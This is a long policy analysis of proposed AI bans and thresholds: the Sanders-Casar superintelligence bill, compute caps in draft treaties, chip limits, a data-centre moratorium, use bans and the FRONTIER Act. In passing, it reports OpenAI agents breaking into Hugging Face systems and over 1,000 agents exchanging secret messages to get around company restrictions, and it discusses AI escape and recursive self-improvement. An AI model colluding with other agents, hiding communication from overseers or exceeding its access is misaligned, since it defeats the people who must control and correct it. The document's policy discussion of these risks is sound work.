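Crowell & Moring describe such traits as the definition of superintelligence, while Reason describes them as a separate category. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities but the destruction of superintelligence, so a model that could hack might have to be deleted under Crowell & Moring's reading but only retrained under Reason's. Reason's reading is more convincing because it quotes the bill's separate term for these traits.

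The list makes the ban much broader than its title suggests. In a release on 23 September, the sponsors said that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies have today. A court might read "automate" as requiring AI to do all of the research, which would weaken the argument that current systems meet that part of the definition. The argument about hacking is harder to dispute, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

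According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of these traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use. The law could therefore apply to an investor, or to someone who had downloaded a copy. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action forcing it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The Standard reports that people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

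The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a blog post by the software engineer Ganglani (2026), contrasts the prison term with the heaviest fine under the EU AI Act, which is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, which an executive can't do with a prison term.

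Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to build a banned system. If the bill had been law and OpenAI had kept developing Astra after announcing that it could not rule out a critical hacking ability in the model, the announcement would have been useful evidence against the company. The prospect of such evidence might make companies stop sooner. It might also make them more careful about what they put in writing, which would be a loss because regulators and the public learned about Astra largely from OpenAI's own statements.

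### The pause and its compute threshold

The bill also includes a temporary pause, which, unlike the permanent ban, depends on a numerical threshold. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Under the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules.

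This is almost the same threshold as the EU's, but here it would stop the work altogether. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which anyone can download, is above it. Read literally, the pause would forbid a hospital from fine-tuning its own copy to summarise patients' notes, or a developer from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw. The Standard mentions no exception for either.

The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which neither the EU nor California requires. The secretary would still have to decide whether the threshold should rise with the largest models or fall as algorithms improve. The figure in the statute would apply at first, because nobody could adjust it before the secretary took office.

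When the pause ends depends on politics as well as safety. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong it by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the pause could try to shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. After the pause, according to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, which amounts to licensing. So the bill, though known for its ban, would also need a compute threshold and, later, an agency able to judge individual models.

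### What would count as recursive self-improvement

Casar told reporters in September that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. In November, Casar proposed a separate "skinny bill" that would stop recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill.

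Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored that bill, plans his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, citing news reports, it would prohibit models *capable* of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, which makes it a pause. It would also create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has published a framework that would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

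All of these proposals have to account for AI already writing much of the code at the leading developers. Reason notes that METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI in research. Whether such use violates a ban depends on how the ban is worded.

Common Dreams describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A company could comply with a ban on that by having an employee approve each step. But human involvement puts no firm limit on speed. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

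1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If people do only 5 per cent of the work and AI does the rest in almost no time, research goes about 20 times faster, even though people take part throughout.

The September bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" deals with speed directly, but it is vague. Suppose writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI does it ten times faster. The whole project then goes about 1.6 times faster, which one official might call a great acceleration and another might not. Counting how much code AI writes wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because researchers also spend time choosing experiments and waiting for results.

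Khanna's plan and the September bill both define their bans by what a model can do, not by how anyone uses it. An accounting firm that used a model only to process invoices could therefore have a banned system if the model was also good at AI research. Congress could instead forbid companies to use AI to develop its successors, but then inspectors would have to monitor work inside the companies and distinguish banned work from ordinary automation. For example, Ganglani considers software that automatically searches for better training settings a weak form of self-improvement, but developers used such software long before anyone worried about losing control of it.

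A skinny bill might do better to bar companies from using a new model in AI research for a fixed period, as Amodei suggests. An inspector could check dates and access records without having to decide when a model's help with research becomes self-improvement. However, a waiting period would only slow self-improvement, and Casar wants to stop it.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the September bill to four cases, using the sponsors' wording of 23 September for the performance and disempowerment tests. The answers are the most plausible readings, but a court could disagree with several.

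| Case | Performance test | Disempowerment test | Precursor traits | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats experts in mathematics but fails at long office tasks | Depends on how assessors choose domains | Probably not met | Probably met if it greatly speeds up AI research | Applies from 10^25 operations |
| Many cooperating agents | Depends on whether the group is one system | Possibly met | Met if they can break into secured computers | Depends on the model's training, not the number of agents |
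| Narrow biological design model | Not met | Probably not met | Met if it gives "uplift" to weapons design | Usually does not apply |
| Model trained with less than 10^25 operations | Could be met | Could be met | Could be met | Does not apply |

Suppose assessors choose 20 domains, and the mathematical model beats the average professional in 12 of them but the best specialists in only five. It exceeds human performance in most domains only if "human" means an average professional. Assessors could also change the result by dividing the domains differently. Splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory would add to the model's wins, while splitting office work into scheduling, budgeting and negotiation would add to its losses.

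Long tasks cause a further difficulty because small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 200-step task only 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish 82 per cent of the time. A fairly small improvement could therefore turn a model that does office work poorly into one that does it well, and the developer might not know in advance which update would do this.

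S. 2938, the testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. A ban that applied only to AI capable of this would not cover the mathematical model until the model became more reliable. Sanders and Casar's list of precursor traits would probably cover it before then, because it could already do a great deal of AI research.

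The sponsors had cooperating agents in mind when they wrote their bill. Their release of 3 September describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. A group of agents could do far more than any one person, even if each agent were worse than a person at most things.

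It is unclear what the group's performance should be compared with. A thousand agents running around the clock work 168,000 hours a week, the same as 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks. They could outperform one person at almost any work that can be divided up, but perhaps not a large company. If the law treats the group as one system, a customer who connects a thousand individually legal agents may have developed an illegal superintelligence, and the company that trained the model may not know. If the performance test applies only to individual agents, a developer could avoid it by dividing one powerful system into many weaker ones.

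Ganglani says a model that can design a pathogen would arguably count as superintelligence under the bill, even if it could do nothing else. That follows from his description of the test, under which a system qualifies if it could *cause* a catastrophe. In the Los Angeles Times version, the system must be able to plan and execute one. A program that proposes molecules can't order equipment, grow a virus or release it, so it would probably not meet that test.

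The ban on weapons uplift would be more likely to cover it. There may be little difference between using AI to design drugs and using it to design weapons. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to find toxic molecules, and a program has to recognise toxicity to help chemists avoid it. If any help with weapons design counts as uplift, the ban could cover many ordinary drug-safety tools, although Casar told reporters he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. If only substantial help counts, officials need a way to measure how much a program helps, and they face the problems of capability testing again.

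A model below 10^25 operations is exempt from the pause but still covered by the ban. This is an advantage over a pure compute threshold, because a small model that learned from a much larger one could stay below the line and still be good at hacking. But the ban gives no developer a safe harbour. Even a university group with a tiny model would, in principle, have to make sure its model had none of the six traits. A poker program, for instance, deceives humans when it bluffs. No sensible prosecutor would bring that case, but the researchers would be relying on the prosecutor's good sense, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

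### The argument that a ban is simpler

Casar calls the bill "a simple proposal". One reason to agree is that a ban seems to avoid the question of how much risk to accept. A licensing agency has to decide whether a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is too high, and then whether a particular model exceeds that level. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". On this view, there is no need to estimate the odds because no one should take the risk at all.

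ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban gives up large benefits, including medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. A ban therefore does set an acceptable level of risk, namely zero, and accepts whatever that costs. Supporters can reply that they only need a rough idea of the odds. Suppose success would bring a benefit B, catastrophe would bring a loss L, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Going ahead has a negative expected value when:

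p > B / (B + L)

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the ban is justified whenever the probability of that loss is above 1 per cent. Two people who put the risk at 5 per cent and 50 per cent can therefore support the same law. A licensing agency would have to settle their disagreement, or at least greatly narrow it.

That is a good reply for superintelligence itself, provided people roughly agree on the size of the gains and losses, but it doesn't help with the rest of the bill. A precursor trait is one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and almost any improvement in AI could do so with some small probability. Officials would have to decide what probability is low enough to allow, and set an acceptable level of risk for every advanced model they approved after the pause. ITIF's objection is stronger here too, because the bill would hold back many systems that are far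 from superintelligent.

Supporters could also argue that attempts to build superintelligence are easy to recognise before they succeed, because companies say openly that they are trying and need enormous projects to do it. A law could forbid the attempt itself, much as the law does with nuclear weapons.

Ganglani disputes this, claiming that no existing model meets the definition, so enforcing it becomes "a forecasting problem". His evidence that today's models are far from meeting it is thin, since he relies mainly on benchmarks he maintains himself. But his general point is sound. Inspectors can look for the particular materials a nuclear weapon needs, such as highly enriched uranium, whereas superintelligence uses the same chips, code and data as an ordinary chatbot. Developers also cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it.

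A ban on attempts would work best against a company that announced its goal. If violators could go to prison, companies would stop announcing it and say they were building a better research assistant, which might be true. Supporters can answer that precursor traits give earlier warning. This is right for some traits, such as the ability to break into secure systems, which a model demonstrates by doing it. But inspectors find such traits by testing models that already exist, and by then the developer may have broken the law.

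The remaining advantage is that ordinary people can tell what they may do. Almost everyone can ignore the ban because they aren't trying to build superintelligence. Ganglani, a critic of the bill, tells people who build apps on top of AI that they are not the target. By contrast, someone who wants to know whether a model's training used more than 10^25 operations has to find out how its developer trained it, and perhaps whether that total includes discarded text.

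This is true of the ban on superintelligence alone, but much less so once the six traits are included. The word "superintelligence" has also become confusing. President Trump announced in September that federal documents would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A statute can define its own terms, so this shouldn't change the bill's legal meaning, but a voter who hears that Congress may ban superintelligence could reasonably think the ban covers all AI.

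American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids. The uncertainty might be acceptable if the penalty were only a civil fine. Defenders might say that it mostly affects a handful of large companies with good lawyers, and that it is useful if it makes them stay well away from banned work. The new department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of permitted work, or by exempting models below a certain size unless there was specific evidence of danger. Most developers would find the size exemption easier to use, but it would make the ban depend on another compute threshold.

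## Bans defined by size, place or use

A legislature can avoid defining superintelligence by banning something an inspector can count or see, such as a training run above a set size, an undeclared cluster of chips, a new data centre or a particular use of AI. The benefit of such a ban depends on how closely the thing it forbids is linked to the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Caps on training

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest cap, 10^24 operations. This draft treaty forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", and the cap is meant to make that ban enforceable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025)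 describes a "Compute Pause Button", for which Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap of 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) propose the highest cap, 10^27.

The table applies each cap to the estimates for GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) and Grok 4 (5 × 10^26).

| Proposal | Lower line | Prohibition | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | 10^24 | Forbidden, at 20 times the cap | Forbidden, at 500 times the cap |
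| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 | Forbidden, at twice the cap | Forbidden, at 50 times the cap |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence from 10^25 | 10^27 | Allowed with a licence | Allowed with a licence |
| Aguirre | Registration from 10^25 | 10^27 | Allowed after registration | Allowed, at half the cap |

Scher's prohibition starts well below the lowest thresholds that Miotti and Aguirre propose. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B, a model anyone can download, with about 5 × 10^24 operations. Scher's proposal would have banned that training run, while Aguirre's would not have required OpenAI to report it.

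In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes only registration and reporting at 10^25 FLOP, though Koopmanschap and Barten class this as a licensing threshold. Under his proposal, whether a model needs a licence depends on how autonomous, general and intelligent it is. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, so OpenAI could have trained it without prior approval.

His cap is also tighter than it looks because, unlike the European Commission, he counts the compute used to train a "teacher" model toward the total for any "student" model that learns from it. Even a small student of a very large teacher could therefore come close to the cap.

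None of this would require deleting existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded. They would instead cap further training of old models at 10^23 operations, which would let Meta's largest Llama 3 model train on about 41 billion more tokens. A hospital that fine-tuned it on a million patient notes of 1,000 tokens each would use about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. The Sanders-Casar pause, read literally, would stop the hospital from doing this.

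### Why the caps are a thousandfold apart

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and most of these proposals say so. They differ on what to do in the meantime.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. In a post defending the numbers, MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It therefore wants a cap below today's best models, even though it doesn't think those models pose the danger it wants to prevent. It also expects any treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a 10^24 training run two years from now would match a 9 × 10^24 run today. MIRI admits that even this cap is risky, since 10^24 operations might already be enough to train a dangerous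 model.

Aguirre set his compute cap at 10^27 because that was larger than any training run at the time, and says a larger or smaller number might turn out to be justified. He can accept a higher cap because he doesn't rely on it alone. He would also apply safety standards, licences and strict liability to AI below the cap. Strict liability makes developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. He intends the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence if everything else fails.

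According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* would also channel all frontier development through a single international body, so a model between 10^25 and 10^27 would already be under close control. Miotti made an earlier proposal in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, gives that proposal's threshold as 10^21, a millionth of the later cap of 10^27.

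The 10^25 figure seems to come mostly from precedent. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulatory proposals often cite it as an initial ceiling, and PauseAI, a campaign group that one of them belongs to, proposes the same number. A familiar figure is easier to negotiate, but the EU chose this one to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and that choice doesn't show that 10^25 is the right ceiling.

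I doubt any of these caps fits the harm well. Scher's would forbid many models that people have used for years without catastrophe. Aguirre's would have forbidden no existing model when he proposed it, but one critic of Anthropic now estimates leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, so it would probably restrict some today.

The proposals differ in who could correct a badly set cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues would convene experts regularly and lower the cap when a broad set of tests showed that smaller training runs matched older, larger ones. Under the draft treaty, the head of a technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency, much faster than the EU or California could change their thresholds. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

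A cap on training also leaves researchers free to find better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues add a ban on research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree before training started. One reason Scher and colleagues give is that algorithms can improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

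The research ban requires somebody to decide which research leads toward superintelligence, the kind of judgement the compute cap was supposed to avoid. A paper on using chips more efficiently might help a hospital run a diagnostic model and also help a laboratory train a larger model. Exemptions also require judgement, because the technical body could allow runs above the cap for self-driving cars, medical technology and other work it considers safe.

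### Limits on chips

Someone who wanted to break a training cap would need chips, which are easier to find than a computation. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners who had to move their chips would still own them and could use them remotely.

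Scher and colleagues derive the number from their training thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and higher caps.

| Cluster | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
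| 100 H100s | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A lower cap is much harder to police because breaking it takes fewer chips, and smaller sites are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect sites of about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Breaking a 10^27 FLOP cap within a year would take more than 30,000 chips, while the 100 chips in a container could break a 10^24 FLOP cap in four months. Active concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 chips or more.

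MIRI itself says that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Its treaty would also rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians, which could find some sites that satellites miss. Export controls and tracking at the factory would help with new chips, since only a few companies can make them, but not with chips already in a warehouse.

To stop people from splitting a large cluster into small ones, the definition counts chips together if they are in the same place, joined by a fast connection, or working on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building crosses it. If two university departments in one building each had two such servers, they would probably cross it together, even if one studied protein folding, the other studied galaxies, and they had never shared a computation.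 The definition is over-inclusive, but it leads to monitoring, which is much easier to justify for a harmless laboratory than closure.

Aguirre would also limit how fast a finished system can run, to 10^20 FLOP/s. A training cap alone wouldn't prevent someone from running an existing model at enormous scale. His limit would, but a provider could also exceed it just by having many users. A billion answers a day, at the 10^16 operations each that a long chain of reasoning takes, average about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the provider served them from one cluster, it would be over the limit by Aguirre's method of approximation, even if every request were harmless.

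### A moratorium on data centres

Senator Sanders proposed a ban based on buildings six months before his bill on superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. A site under common ownership counts as one if it meets either of two tests:

- its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale"
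- it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling on its hardware

An inspector could apply the second test using the building plans and the electricity contract. But because the test has no AI criterion, a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled weather-forecasting supercomputer would count as an "artificial intelligence data center" even if it never ran an AI model. The first test is limited to AI but sets no minimum size, so it is unclear whether a two-megawatt site that runs a popular chatbot operates "at scale".

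The word "upgrading" matters at least as much as the definition. Chips wear out and new ones are faster, so a company that replaced its old chips with new ones would probably be upgrading. If a court agreed, the moratorium would gradually freeze the computing power of existing sites as well as the number of sites. It might also stop an operator from installing a cooling system that uses less water, because the bill makes no exception for improvements.

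The moratorium is badly under-inclusive as a way to limit dangerous AI, because every existing data centre could keep training. A site at the 20-megawatt threshold holds roughly 20,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 run in about two months. The moratorium would limit future growth, which matters if the largest runs keep getting larger, but it would not prevent anyone from training a dangerous model with today's hardware.

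A megawatt limit is a much better proxy for the harms that worry people who live near a data centre. Electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution all depend on what somebody builds and how much power it draws. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each site's energy and water use, noise and emissions, though not on its effect on consumers' electricity bills. The limit is a sensible trigger for a law about the grid, but the bill also uses it to protect jobs and "the future of humanity".

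To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws under which the government approves AI products before release, workers share the gains, and policies prevent job losses from AI. New data centres could not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject the centres. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

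Some of these conditions are close to impossible to guarantee. A new data centre that draws any power from a gas plant adds something to climate change, and no law can ensure that AI displaces nobody. In practice, ending the moratorium would depend mostly on Congress expressly terminating it. A later Congress could decide that its laws were good enough, or simply repeal the moratorium. The conditions are better understood as what the sponsor wants in return for letting construction resume. They include federal approval of AI products, so this very simple ban would end in licensing.

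Companies could respond by building abroad, so the bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work generally, to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country would qualify today. The export ban would close the gap, but it would also cut off allies that regulate AI in other ways. To enforce the bill at home, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine.

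### Bans on particular uses

Bans on specific uses have had the most success in becoming law. The EU AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025, regardless of the model's size. Among other things, companies may not indiscriminately scrape images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, or use AI to infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Authorities may not use profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The Act also bans certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation.

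These bans avoid most of the difficulties with compute because the forbidden act is often the harm itself, or one step away from it. A regulator can decide whether a company scraped ten million faces without estimating the compute used in a training run. The emotion rule matches the harm less closely. It covers software that infers an employee's mood from a face or voice, but the Commission reads it as leaving out software that does so from typed messages, which a worker might find equally intrusive. The manipulation ban is closer to a standard than a rule, since it depends on whether a technique distorted someone's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

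The 2026 amendments ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban on child sexual abuse material should block almost nothing legitimate, because no legitimate customer wants it. Intimate images of adults are harder to regulate, because the harm usually depends on consent, which isn't visible in the picture. A ban's reach also depends on whether it targets the image or the tool. A general image generator can produce both advertisements and abusive images, so a ban on every tool capable of producing abuse would cover much of the industry.

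California's ban on AI-only firing decisions does not cover decisions in which a person takes part. If a manager spends ten seconds approving each of 200 dismissals that software recommends, the ban does not apply, but the employees face almost the same risk of losing their jobs to an unnoticed error as if the software had decided alone. A stricter rule could require the manager to examine the evidence independently. That would address the harm better, but an inspector would find it harder to check whether the manager had done this than whether somebody had clicked a button.

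Use bans can't replace bans based on size or place for catastrophic risks. Making a biological weapon is already illegal, and someone willing to do it won't be deterred by another rule about software. A model that escaped its developer's control would do harm without anyone putting it to a banned use. People who worry about these cases want to prevent such models from being built, so they accept size or place as a cruder proxy for danger.

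### Two older numbers

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for their cap, because a number avoids disputes over what vaguer words mean. The two sides still had disputes over measurement, because each estimated the other's tests from seismic waves, and the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but some seismologists disputed this. The treaty took full legal effect only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better measurements, including some at each other's test sites.

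Both governments nevertheless said they would observe the limit starting in 1976. It was high enough for them to keep developing weapons, and more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large warheads. Kilotons also measure a bomb's output, so a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974. FLOP measures an input to training, and the same amount produces a more capable model each year. An underground nuclear test can be detected from the other side of the world by the shaking it causes, but a training run produces no such signal.

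In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. The number was partly arbitrary, but at around 14 days the first trace of a body plan appears, and an embryo soon loses the ability to split into twins. The rule was easy to understand, and laboratories could follow it by counting days.

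The 14-day rule also barely restricted scientists for decades, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for anything like that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition on going further, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended a limit of 28 days. The biological landmark behind the rule hadn't moved, but the rule now stopped experiments people wanted to do.

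Aguirre's cap of 10^27 also started out above anything developers had done, but they caught up with it in about two years rather than three decades. A cap of 10^24 would require them to give up a great deal from the first day. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as evidence that governments sometimes accept limits below what they already have. The great powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships under that treaty, but they could check compliance by counting one another's battleships.

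## Proposals to simplify threshold rules

A training cap simplifies a threshold law by turning it into a flat ban. Other simplifications still let companies build large models. They change what the law measures, who updates the threshold, or what companies must do.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues sort triggers into four types, by whether they measure the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to train the model (compute), the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test) or its impact (such as how many people use it). They would start with the type closest to the law's purpose. For example, legislators who want to spare start-ups can exempt firms with few staff or little revenue, and those who want to prevent the misuse of one dangerous ability can test for that ability.

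Practical problems may then change the choice of measure. A developer knows its compute early, its test results only after training and its number of users only once the model is on sale. Some figures are hard to measure or hard for outsiders to check. Under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether the rule covered them, so outsiders could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was exempt or breaking the law. SB 53 later included much the same considerations in the yearly review of its definitions.

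### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a trigger based on the company. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much this year. They aren't committed to that figure, and say a law could count only spending on compute.

This removes most of the counting problems. It also removes the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, which matters in a law that requires documents with each new release. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or running. It would also report big decisions in between, whether or not the result counts as a new model.

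A company-based law can also address dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to banking, where one failed process can make a safe product risky overnight. It makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through its manufacturer's later actions.

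*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that auditors examine a company's computers, staff procedures and internal use of AI together, because a test of one model can miss a danger that comes from how the company handles it. Ball, Ramakrishnan and Bommasani are among its many authors, although, according to the paper, being listed doesn't mean endorsing every claim.

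The new difficulty is defining which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording covers work meant to produce models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. A company that trains chatbots and advertising software on the same chips would have to divide the cost between the two. Defining the spending takes detailed rules. A draft statute by Ball, for example, counts spending, measured under standard accounting rules, that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, and treats two companies as affiliates if one holds at least 25 per cent of the other's votes. An investor with 24 per cent of a laboratory's votes would be its affiliate only if it had some other form of control.

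Companies could try to stay below the threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that any attempt to do this would be obvious. Their answer is convincing for companies with billion-dollar budgets.

A developer that builds capable models on a small budget is a harder problem. Three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper came out, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. They also worried that such thresholds would cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI.

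The second worry applies much more to thresholds based on headcount or total revenue than to those based on spending on frontier AI. A bank with 200,000 employees and a small AI team would fall far below a $1 billion spending threshold. The first worry does apply to spending thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may one day spread to many firms behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer for regulating those firms. They argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, which is true but doesn't address how to regulate the rest. A compute threshold would hardly do better against a low-cost newcomer, which usually keeps its costs down by using less compute.

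### Money on top of compute

A bill in Congress combines the two approaches. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as California does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It then sorts the developers of these models by money, using totals for the previous 36 months that include affiliates.

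- Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, describing its intended uses and any assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department and hire an outside auditor every year. It normally has to send the department a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months.
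- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the department, to keep assessing whether its safeguards are adequate and to report at least every six months.

The spending tests are lower than they sound because they count spending over 36 months. A company that spends $400 million a year reaches $1.2 billion in that time and meets the spending test for the middle tier, though its annual spending is well below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year.

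Combining compute with spending avoids some of the problems of using either alone. The spending test counts AI development of every kind, so a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software meets the spending threshold, but the bill doesn't cover it unless it also trains a frontier model. Accountants therefore don't have to separate frontier research from other AI work. A start-up that crosses the 10^26 threshold because computing has become cheap has only the lightest duties.

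Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. In Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he says the bill focuses only on the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and not on start-ups. That describes the bill's upper tiers fairly well, but the lowest tier has no financial test.

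The revenue tests also create a gap. Suppose investors give a laboratory $5 billion to build superintelligence, and it plans to sell nothing until it succeeds. Because a developer must pass both tests to move up a tier, the laboratory would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent. The report on each model is due only on release, so the laboratory would have to give the government little beyond incident reports. Dropping the revenue test from the middle tier would close this gap, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no such test.

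The bill also defines an affiliate oddly, as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well correct what looks like a drafting error, but the anti-evasion rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan rely on depend on definitions like this one.

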